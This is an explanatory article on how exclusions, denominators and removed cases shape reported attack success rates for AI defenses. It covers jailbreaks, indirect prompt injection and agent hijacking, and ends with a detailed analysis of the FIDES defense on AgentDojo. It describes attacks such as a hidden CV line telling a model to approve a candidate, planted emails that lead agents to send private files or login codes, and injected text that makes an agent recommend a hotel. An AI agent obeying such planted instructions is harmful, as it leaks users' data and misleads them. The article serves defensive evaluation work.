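# How threat-model exclusions and denominators shape reported AI defense results

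## What a reported defense result measures

Developers of AI systems test a defense by attacking it, and they usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of cases where the attack succeeded divided by the number of cases counted. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that write text by predicting one small piece at a time, together with the software that companies build around them. The meaning of an ASR, even one near zero, depends on choices the testers made, often before they ran any attacks.

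### Attacks and defenses

Companies train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to help anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, catalogs the usual techniques in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For example, an attacker may tell the model to play a character without scruples, or may translate the request into a language the safety training barely covered.

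In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions that the system wrongly follows. The injection is direct when the attacker types it in as a user, adding to the instructions the application's designer wrote. It is indirect when it sits in something the system reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the system. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts the next piece from all of it, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely.

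A planted instruction can do more harm when the model is part of an agent, a program that calls a model in a loop. The model's output picks a tool, such as an email client or a command line, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next prompt. A planted instruction can then send files or run code. CAISI's *Technical Blog*, a January 2025 post by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, calls this "agent hijacking".

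Some defenses change the model itself. Safety training teaches it to refuse, and similar training can teach it to ignore planted instructions. StruQ, which *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) covers, puts instructions and data into separate channels and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instruction channel.

A filter checks the text that goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model, often using a second model trained to spot attacks. Filters also raise false alarms. PIGuard, a paper on one such filter, therefore provides a set of harmless prompts full of words typical of injections, to measure how often a filter wrongly blocks them.

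Other defenders put rules in ordinary software outside the model. The best-known case is CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. It belongs to a group of defenses that *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes as planning the work before the agent reads any untrusted content, so that the content cannot redirect the plan. This can give a guarantee, but only for behavior the rules cover. For example, a rule about which tools the agent may call does not control what the agent tells its user.

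### Threat models

A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say which experiment would show that the defense fails. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a system such as an image classifier err, but the same four elements apply to language models.

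The attacker's goal determines which failures matter. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to pass it as harmless. Getting a harmless program flagged as malicious may be of no use to them, so a tester can reasonably ignore that failure. With a language model, the attack goal is the harmful result the attacker seeks, such as an answer to one forbidden question or the theft of one file.

An attacker's assumed knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, to "black-box", meaning no knowledge of the model's internals. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker fully knows how the defense works. They allow the defender to keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

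Access is what the attacker can use or change. In image research, the attacker may usually alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount, ε. For language models, NIST separates query access, which lets a jailbreaker send prompts, from resource control, which lets an attacker edit a page that the model will later read. An attacker who can modify the model's parameters is far more dangerous, because fine-tuning can remove its refusals.

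That leaves the budget: computing time, money, and above all the number of tries, since every further try is another chance to succeed.

### The fraction and its four choices

For n attack goals, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common form of the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

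Here q<sub>i</sub> is a goal, y<sub>it</sub> is the model's response on attempt t at that goal, and K<sub>i</sub> is the number of attempts. J is the judge (a person, rule or model) that scores each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket equals 1 if at least one attempt at the goal succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the name "attack success rate" misleading because the rate usually measures the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked.

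Anyone who fills in this formula makes four choices:

- which attacks to admit, since the responses depend on the prompts that produced them;
- which cases to count, which fixes n;
- how to combine attempts, because a tester could also treat each attempt as a case of its own;
- what counts as success, which is the work of J.

Suppose a team tests an email agent against five attack goals, A to E. It tries each goal twice, once with an attack from a list it fixed in advance and once with an attack it adapted to the agent's defense. Goals D and E are text-only, meaning the injection changes what the agent tells the user but not which tools it calls.

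| Line | Attack goal | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: send a private file to an outsider | fixed list | no effect |
| 2 | A | adapted | file sent |
| 3 | B: send a login code to an outsider | fixed list | no effect |
| 4 | B | adapted | email with the code written, left as a draft |
| 5 | C: delete the week's meetings | fixed list | run crashed before the agent read the attack |
| 6 | C | adapted | no effect |
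| 7 | D: give the user a false invoice total | fixed list | false total given |
| 8 | D | adapted | false total given |
| 9 | E: point the user to a fake login page | fixed list | no effect |
| 10 | E | adapted | link given |

The team could report any of these rates:

| Counting rule | Successes / cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is a case; only a completed goal is a success | 4 / 10 | 40% |
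| The same, without the crashed run | 4 / 9 | 44% |
| Every goal is a case; one completed attempt is enough | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| The same, and the draft counts as a success | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Attempts from the fixed list only | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| All attempts, without the text-only goals | 1 / 6 | 17% |
| All attempts; text-only successes count as failures | 1 / 10 | 10% |
| Fixed list only, without the text-only goals | 0 / 3 | 0% |

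The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the agent's behavior is the same throughout. The 0% comes from three runs, and in one of them the agent never saw the attack. The 17% and 10% both depend on ruling text-only attacks out of scope. The 17% excludes those attacks from both the numerator and the denominator. The 10% excludes their successes from the numerator but keeps their attempts in the denominator, which makes the defense look better than the remaining evidence supports.

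Results from real tests can change by about as much. CAISI attacked agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated email, banking and similar tools. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used during development.

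### What the rate estimates

Which row of the table is the right one? That depends on what the team wants to know, and Chouldechova and colleagues supply a way of writing this down. They call it a probabilistic threat model, and it has three components:

- A success criterion, s, settles which responses to a given request are undesirable. It stands for perfect judgment, such as that of an expert who applies a company's written policy without error.
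- A goal distribution, 𝒟, specifies which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each one has.
- The conditions, 𝒞, cover the attacker's resources and information, and any constraints on the attack.

These components, together with a rule for combining attempts, define the attack success probability α, the chance that an attacker under those conditions achieves a goal drawn at random from the distribution.

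Nobody can observe α directly. Its definition assumes a distribution of requests and a perfect judge, but testers have only a finite list of requests and a fallible judge. The rate they compute is an estimate of α, which statisticians call the estimand. All four choices in the email example therefore partly determine which α the team is estimating. The 20% from the fixed list estimates how often an attack from that list succeeds on a single try. The 60% estimates how often an attacker reaches a goal when given two tries, one of them adapted to the defense. The two rates estimate different quantities, so a rival product with 20% on its own fixed list would not be three times as secure as this one with its 60%.

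Chouldechova and colleagues compare the mistake to a drug trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that no sample size can fix. They found the same flaw in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which scored one method on the best of 392 responses to each request and the other on a single response. In their account, two rates support a comparison if the quantities behind them are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). A judge that errs more often on one system's answers than on another's undermines measurement validity even when everything else matches.

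A precisely measured rate can still be uninformative if it rests on a bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a tester who counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The tester could measure that rate without error, but it would have nothing to do with safety. The problem also arises outside chatbots. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, warns against directly comparing attacks that trigger a hidden backdoor with attacks that use a visual patch to degrade a robot's performance, because they pose different risks. NIST describes results across the field as "routinely incomparable", because papers do not share assumptions and methods.

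The goal distribution is probably the hardest component to pin down. If it consists of the harmful requests that real users send to a deployed system, α has a clear meaning. But many test sets contain whatever goals their developers thought of, and nobody knows what population those goals represent. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on the statistics of AI benchmarks, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Performance on the wider population is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In the email example, three out of five is the exact result for those five goals, but it is close to worthless as an estimate for everything a thief might want from an email agent.

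An average over goals also hides which goals attackers achieved. CAISI reports an average success rate of 57% over five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. This variation matters because an attacker chooses the goal that benefits them most rather than picking one at random.

The same goes for the choice of attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. One of their definitions of robustness therefore takes the worst result an attacker can force on each input within the allowed limits, then averages over inputs. Testers can seldom compute that worst case, so they try the attacks they have. Judge errors and sampling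 noise aside, the attack success rate they measure is a lower bound, because the best attack the threat model permits does at least as well as the best one they tried.

Refuting a claim that no attack works is much easier than estimating how often attacks work, because one genuine success is enough and no denominator is needed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

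## Stated exclusions: attacks a defense does not claim to stop

Nobody can test a defense against every conceivable attack, so careful authors first limit what they claim. A stated exclusion is a class of attacks, attackers or outcomes that they explicitly leave out of the claim. If an excluded attack later succeeds, the claim still stands, but the attack may still harm the system's users.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, give an unusually clear list. Their defense protects chatbots that fetch documents before answering. It screens the user's message, labels each part of the prompt by origin so that a fetched document should not override the operator's rules, and checks the answer before the user sees it. Across three models it cut the average ASR from 71.4% to 11.3%. Five classes of threat lie outside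 that figure:

- adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an attacker optimizes using the model's internals;
- tampering with training data;
- instructions hidden in images or audio;
- attempts to copy the model or identify its training data;
- ordinary attacks on servers and databases.

The 11.3% covers typed messages and planted documents, and nothing else.

### What testers leave out

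CaMeL, which plans an agent's work before the agent reads untrusted content, assumes that the user's first message is benign and so excludes attacks delivered through it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting CaMeL to company use, objects that a phisher can get an employee to submit a message the phisher wrote, in which case CaMeL would protect a plan that the attacker had helped to write.

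An exclusion by access rules out attacks that require access the attacker supposedly lacks. Ahmed and colleagues exclude adversarial suffixes, arguing that an outsider cannot see the model's internals. That assumption is reasonable for GPT-4o, but anyone can download the weights of their other two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so an attacker could optimize a suffix on a private copy. Even against a closed model, an attacker can develop the attack on a similar open model and test whether it transfers. Carlini and colleagues recommend this as a routine test for image classifiers.

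Testers can also exclude an attack route. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tests whether an attacker can extract a secret string that the application's owner has put in the model's standing instructions. The attacker may send any messages, in any language, over many turns. The test excludes injection through tools, retrieved documents, memory or other agents, so the results apply to a chat window but not to an agent that reads email.

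An exclusion by consequence lets the attack run but does not count some of its effects. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of filters that detect injections, counts an attack as successful whenever the filter passes an injection, regardless of what the model then does. This can make a filter look worse than the complete application, because some of the injections it misses would have had no effect. The same kind of exclusion can also make a defense look better, as with CaMeL, which does not protect against text-only attacks.

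The last kind of exclusion limits the attacker's tries, time or computing power. Ahmed and colleagues set no such limit and assume unlimited automated probing. But their experiment used a fixed set of prepared samples, so the 11.3% does not measure what unlimited probing would achieve.

### Limitations, biased samples and dropped cases

Three other things can look like a stated exclusion. One is an admitted limitation, where the authors acknowledge that they did not test an attack their claim covers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, a defense that restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model, using one weak model and one family of attacks. The authors warn that an attack using only tools the agent already has permission to call could still succeed. Such a success would count against the defense, because nobody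 had ruled the attack out of scope.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) does not test attacks that build up over several messages, which is a limitation. It also excludes certain other attacks from its threat model, which covers only models reached through a programming interface. Its example is an attack exploiting ShadowPrompt, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome that came to light in March 2026. A user only had to visit a malicious page for the attacker to inject instructions.

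A biased sample is harder to spot than a stated exclusion, because nothing in the paper discloses that the test cases poorly represent the attacks the defense claims to stop. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs many defenses against many test suites, found that defenses which work on one suite often fail on others, which a list of exclusions would not have revealed.

Testers also drop some cases after the runs have begun. The Progent study left out AgentDojo's travel tasks because the small model kept falling into very long loops, which made the runs too expensive. The study disclosed this, and the reason has no obvious connection with whether attacks succeeded. If a team instead ran 100 cases, saw 15 attacks succeed, and then removed those 15 as unrealistic, the resulting 0 out of 85 would be meaningless, because the same procedure gives 0% for any defense, however weak. When a team fixes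 an exclusion in advance, it at least removes the failed attacks in a class along with the successful ones.

### The arithmetic of an exclusion

Let *e* be the share of cases that the testers exclude, *a* the success rate on the included cases, and *b* the success rate on the excluded ones. The testers report *a*. The rate over the full suite is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

An attacker who is free to choose between the two classes does better than this average and gets the larger of *a* and *b*.

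Suppose testers exclude 20 of the 100 cases in a suite. Attacks succeed in 15 of those 20 and in none of the other 80, so *e* = 0.2, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.75.

| Rate | Successes / cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, with the exclusion | 0 / 80 | 0% |
| Full suite | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Attacker chooses the class | 15 / 20 | 75% |

The full-suite rate differs from the reported one by *e*(*b* − *a*), so it depends heavily on *e*, which depends only on how many cases of each class somebody happened to write. If the suite had 980 included cases and the same 20 excluded ones, the full-suite rate would fall to 1.5%, while the attacker who chooses the class would still succeed 75% of the time. A reader therefore needs *b* on its own, with its number of cases, even when the full-suite rate is published next to the reported one. The number of cases matters because, with only 20, a 95% confidence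 interval around 75% runs from about 50% to about 90%.

The 75% also holds only if the attacker can mount the excluded attacks and their results are worth having. If a real barrier stops the attacker, *a* is the right number. Exclusions can also make a defense look worse, because leaving those cases out raises the reported rate when *b* is lower than *a*.

If the attacker can try both classes on the same goal, the success rate lies between the larger of *a* and *b* and their sum (capped at 100%), depending on how many goals both classes succeed on. To measure it directly, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the best attack on it before averaging. Reporting only the attack with the highest average can miss inputs on which only a generally weaker attack works.

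### The small-perturbation rule for image classifiers

Researchers argued out most of these issues on image classifiers, roughly between 2014 and 2019. The standard threat model of that period gave the attacker an image *x* and allowed any altered image *x′* that stayed within a distance ε of it:

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

The distance is usually a mathematical norm, hence the name "norm-bounded". The L<sub>∞</sub> norm caps the change to any single pixel, the L<sub>2</sub> norm caps the combined size of all the changes, and the L<sub>0</sub> norm caps the number of pixels changed. A common choice was an L<sub>∞</sub> bound of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Defenses that stated this bound did not claim to stop attacks that changed any pixel by more.

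There were good reasons to set some limit on how much an attacker could change an image. Without one, an attacker could replace a photo of a cat with one of a dog, and the answer "dog" would then be correct. A small enough change leaves the right answer the same, so a program can score any number of altered images without a person labeling them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that the researchers who introduced the measure meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Ian Goodfellow, one of those researchers, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

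The hope mostly failed. The best defenses worked by training directly on the measure, and they did not generalize. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that a defense built for one type of change gives no guarantee against others and sometimes makes the model more vulnerable to them. In the terms used above, lowering *a* can raise *b*. They proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting. When they trained a model on three types of bounded attack at once, it reached only 50% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that researchers consider easy.

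Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that real attackers seldom face such a limit. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers, many of which cited security as their motive. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. People who pirate a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Many papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead.

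The paper also describes an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many published defenses made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended model did, so they were weaker against this attack. The paper does acknowledge that some limits on attackers are realistic. For example, a social media site might ban a user after one forbidden upload, leaving an attacker very few tries.

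The best MNIST defense of the time assumed that an attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, and nobody had broken it under that limit. Gilmer and colleagues instead changed only background pixels, by any amount, which left every digit readable to a person. The defense's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

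This is a strong argument that results under the small-perturbation rule are weak evidence about security, but the rule can still be useful for research. Carlini and colleagues agree that it matches real threats poorly, but they consider a classifier that fails under it almost certain to fail against a less restricted attacker too. Failure under the rule is therefore informative, even though success leaves most of the security question unanswered.

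### Claims that failed on their own terms

Defenses often failed even against the attacks they claimed to stop. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. The study excluded two defenses that offered mathematical proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers without such access. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each defense within its stated threat model, using the same type of data and the same limit on changes to the image. Exceeding the limit would often have been easier, but it would not have shown that the original claims were false.

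Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and the strongest attacks follow it step by step. These seven defenses made the gradient useless, for instance by adding random changes or a processing step that has no gradient. The standard attacks then failed, but images that fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues got around these defenses in several ways. When a step had no gradient, they ran the real defense forwards and used a smooth approximation of that step when working backwards to the pixels. When the defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

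They broke six of the seven completely, which in practice meant an accuracy between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially. Here are some of the results, all for an L<sub>∞</sub> limit of 0.031:

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding each pixel's brightness as a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus training on attack images | 80% | 30% |
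| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The new attacks could not push accuracy below the reported figures for the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Both defenses worked by training on attack images. The better one kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so adding the recoding step to that kind of training had lowered accuracy.

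The random-resizing paper dismissed a stronger attack, one that covers many more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. This informal exclusion by compute budget hid the defense's weakness. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind. They see no point in assuming a limit of a few thousand attack steps, and they do not consider a defense more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

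### What the 2019 guidelines ask of a threat model

Several of the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues wrote the following year concern exclusions. They ask defenders to state a threat model precise enough to test, to justify any limit on changes to the input, and, if the motive is security, to choose an adversary that resembles a real one. Under the guidelines, a threat model may limit what the attacker can do to the system, but not the method of attack. Carlini and colleagues can think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps of an optimization but not 1,000.

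Defenders who claim a method is generally robust should also test it on rotated and shifted images, common kinds of image damage, and random noise, without having trained on any of these. If the method works only on images, they should say so.

The guidelines also apply to attackers. If a paper claims robustness up to an L<sub>2</sub> distance of 1.5, an attack that uses a different limit may be useful research, but it does not break the defense.

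Because any single limit ε is arbitrary, another recommendation is to plot the attack success rate against ε, increasing ε until attacks always succeed. Readers can then pick the limit that fits their own situation. If the rate never reaches 100%, the attack is faulty, since an attacker with no limit should always succeed.

### Exclusions without a natural boundary

Language models have no accepted equivalent of ε. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* attributes this to a difference in what counts as a failure. The right label for an image depends on the image, so researchers had to limit how far an attacker could change it. But a language model should not help build a weapon whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always allow any prompt. Many also let the attacker fine-tune the model, which would have made attacking an image classifier trivial. Some prompts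 still have to be excluded, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence, which reveals no new weakness, but there is no agreed rule for deciding which ones.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limited their threat model to prompts that read enough like ordinary text, because many automated jailbreaks contain gibberish. They measured the resemblance by how often each pair of neighboring words or word fragments occurs in a large collection of documents, and set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They also recorded the computing power each attack used. The filter stopped the strongest existing attack in its original form. After they adapted that attack to the filter, its average success rate over ten models was 82%, only slightly below the 89% it reached without the filter.

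Rando and colleagues still favor narrow, formal problems like these for scientific work, because researchers can at least measure progress on them. They add that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade.

For agents, the boundaries now tend to be categories of attack rather than distances. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) sort indirect prompt injections by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the planted instruction waits for a condition or tries to alter the agent's long-term memory. They want researchers who propose a defense to state which categories they tested, which ones the defense addresses and which are out of scope. One benefit is that readers can tell a badly built defense from one that could never have worked against a given attack. For example, some defenses limit what untrusted content can make an agent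 do. If a malicious document gets the agent to save a rule in its memory, the agent may treat that rule as trusted guidance in a later session. Better code would not fix this, because the defense also needs control over what enters the memory.

Chang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of attack category matters for a current model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They made a variant of each of 40 attack cases from AgentDojo. In the variants, the planted instruction applied only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of a tool call or answer but not which tools the agent called. On the original cases, every setup they tried had an ASR of 0%, including the model with no added defense. On the variants, the ASR was 17.5% (seven of 40) for the undefended model, 20% (eight) with a defense called MELON, and 2.5% (one) with CaMeL. The one-case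 difference between MELON and no defense is too small to be meaningful. CaMeL stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks with it. Pooling the original cases and the variants gives the undefended model an ASR of 8.75%, half of what an attacker would get by using only the variants.

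## A worked case: from three successful attacks to zero

In May 2025, Microsoft researchers published FIDES, a defense for tool-using agents. When they tested it, the benchmark counted an average of three attacks as successful. The researchers reviewed those cases, decided that none was a real prompt injection, and reported zero. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives both numbers and explains the difference, so readers can judge each step from three to zero.

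### How FIDES works

FIDES is designed on the assumption that anything the model reads might fool it. It therefore limits what the agent can do afterwards, rather than trying to make the model resist planted instructions. Every piece of data carries two labels, and ordinary software checks them before a tool runs.

The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from even one untrusted source is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

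The conversation the model sees also has a label. It starts as trusted because it contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions. Once the model reads an untrusted email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the model requests from then on. An agent that relied only on labels would therefore lose its riskier tools as soon as it opened the inbox.

FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

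1. The model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted parts of each email in variables and shows the model only the variables' names, so the conversation stays trusted.
2. The model asks a second, "quarantined" model to summarize the variables. This second model has no tools. FIDES stores its summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The model asks to send a Slack message to the colleague, giving the name of the summary variable as the text.
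4. FIDES checks the policy for that tool. The model chose the tool and the recipient without having read the emails, so FIDES inserts the summary and sends the message.

An instruction planted in one of the emails reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by causing the quarantined model to return an empty one. If a task requires the main model to read the text itself, the main model can open the variable, but the conversation is then untrusted.

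The policies combine two rules. The first, which Costa and colleagues call the consequential-action policy, lets a tool run only if the model requested it from a trusted conversation. The second, the confidentiality policy, lets data go only to people allowed to read it. In the test, it also blocked messages containing untrusted links, which can carry data out. Sending money, changing a password, deleting a file and booking a hotel all required a trusted conversation. Sending an email, posting a Slack message or creating a calendar event was allowed if it satisfied either rule.

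In the threat model, the attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. The attacker wants the agent to take undesired actions, such as leaking confidential data. The user, the developer's instructions, the models and the tool descriptions are all trusted. Costa and colleagues also treat the agent's replies to its user as inconsequential, so FIDES shows them without checking any policy. They mention this in their description of the policies, not in the threat model.

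### The test on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack workspace. Each test case pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, called an injection task. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attack text sits where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. Fixed checks in code then determine whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, so the score does not depend on another model's judgment.

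Costa and colleagues used 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, and paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. In their attack, Tool Knowledge, the attacker knows the agent's tools and tells the agent which ones to call. It is the strongest version of the attack that AgentDojo's leaderboard ranked most effective against GPT-4o, the model these agents used. All results are averages over five runs.

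These are the key rows of their results, with corrected counts in parentheses where they removed cases. The basic planner is an ordinary agent. The variable-passing planner hides untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, but cannot open them or query a second model.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies | 33 | 19 (11) | 48 | 60 | 160 (152) |
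| FIDES, no policies | 1 | 2 (0) | 7 | 13 | 23 (21) |
| Basic planner with policies | 0 | 11 (0) | 0 | 7 (0) | 20 (0) |
| Variable-passing planner with policies | 0 | 14 (0) | 0 | 0 | 14 (0) |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0) | 3 (0) |

In the May 2025 version of the paper, the suite figures for the basic planner with policies add up to 18, not the printed 20. Rounding could explain the gap only if each of the four averages had been rounded down by 0.4, so a misprint is more likely, but the corrected total is zero either way.

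The table gives no denominators. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on another defense, counts 949 pairs in version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo: 560 in the office suite, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. If FIDES was tested on the same pairs, the attack succeeded against the unprotected basic planner about 17% of the time, from 6% in the office suite to 57% in Slack. That is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' statement that almost all attacks succeed against this planner. The three successful attacks against FIDES would be 0.3% of all pairs, or 3% of those in Slack.

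Removing cases lowered the unprotected planner's total by only 5%, but it reduced the total to zero for every agent with policies. A large relative change is expected when a defense works, because few real successes remain and unusual cases make up most of the count. Still, the zeros depend entirely on the removals. Costa and colleagues also reviewed just the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes, so their review could only lower the counts and would have missed any real success that the benchmark had not scored as one.

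They give three reasons for removing cases, but not the number of cases removed for each.

### Blocked calls that the benchmark scored as successes

One of the Slack attacks tries to get the agent to invite an outsider to the workspace. AgentDojo checks whether the agent called the invitation tool, not whether the call went through. It therefore counts the attack as successful even when FIDES's policy blocks the call and nobody is invited.

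Removing such a case corrects a measurement error, because anyone who looked at the workspace afterwards would agree that the attack had failed, even if they knew nothing about FIDES. Such errors are not surprising, since NIST evaluators also fixed various bugs in AgentDojo's hijacking scenarios before using them.

The correction assumes that a blocked call stays blocked. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature. The launch post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes a setting that turns a blocked call into a request for the user's approval. With that setting on, the attack fails only if the user refuses. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They assume that a person would catch such calls,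 but warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking.

For a product that asks its users for approval, it is therefore useful to count attempted calls as well as completed ones. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a different defense, reports a "relaxed" count that includes attempts to carry out the harmful action, even with wrong or incomplete details. A similar count for FIDES would show how often attacks reach an approval request.

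### Actions that the policy permits

One of the travel attacks makes the agent create a calendar event with no participants, which FIDES allows because no information leaks. For the same reason, a planted instruction can make the agent post a Slack message if the message contains no links and everyone in the channel may already read the content. Costa and colleagues do not count either as a real injection.

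This removal is much harder to accept as a correction. The attacker wanted the event, the agent created it, and the user never asked for it. An observer who did not know the policy would call that a successful attack. If the policy decides what counts as an attack, a defense whose policy permitted every tool call would also report zero successful attacks. Accepting the removal therefore means accepting the policy as a definition of harm. That may be reasonable for an empty calendar event, but it seems less reasonable for a false announcement in the user's name that tomorrow's meeting is cancelled, which could do harm without a secret or a link.

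Even the calendar event may be harmful. Rebholz points out that an attacker could plant instructions in an event's description (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a blog post for the security vendor Evoke that shares the paper's title). An agent that treats the user's calendar as trusted may follow them the next time the user asks about the day's meetings. This resembles the memory attack that Chang and colleagues describe. FIDES would stop the calendar attack if the developer had labelled event descriptions as untrusted.

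Costa and colleagues reply that they could easily change the policy to block these actions. They could, but a stricter policy would probably also block some legitimate tasks. With policies on, the basic planner still completed 73% of travel tasks when nobody attacked it. Costa and colleagues attribute this to the many travel tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks. Their task-completion figures benefit from the lenient policy, while their corrected security figures leave out the attacks it lets through. It would have been fairer to test a stricter policy and report its completion rate, or to keep the lenient policy and count the attacks it permits.

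It is also unclear whether they applied this rule to every agent, because they don't break down the removed cases by reason. They removed none of the unprotected basic planner's 60 successful Slack attacks. If some of the Slack cases removed for the agents with policies were harmless messages, the unprotected planner presumably sent similar ones, and those still count against it. If all the removed Slack cases were blocked calls, there is no inconsistency, and FIDES's change from three to zero is a plain correction.

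### The planted hotel recommendation

Another travel attack requires no tool call. The injection tells the agent to say that the user should absolutely visit a certain hotel because it is "incredibly gorgeous". Costa and colleagues removed these successes because the attack neither changes what the agent does nor leaks private data. They state that FIDES does not protect against it.

Their reason is that restricting replies would make FIDES less useful. The software could check a reply as easily as a tool call and allow only text from trusted sources. But someone who asks what guests think of a hotel wants to read what strangers wrote. The paper classifies every travel task in AgentDojo as requiring a model to process untrusted text. FIDES already gives up a lot of usefulness. With policies on, it completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected basic planner. Costa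 and colleagues add that the planted text keeps its untrusted label, so an application could mark it on the screen or block it.

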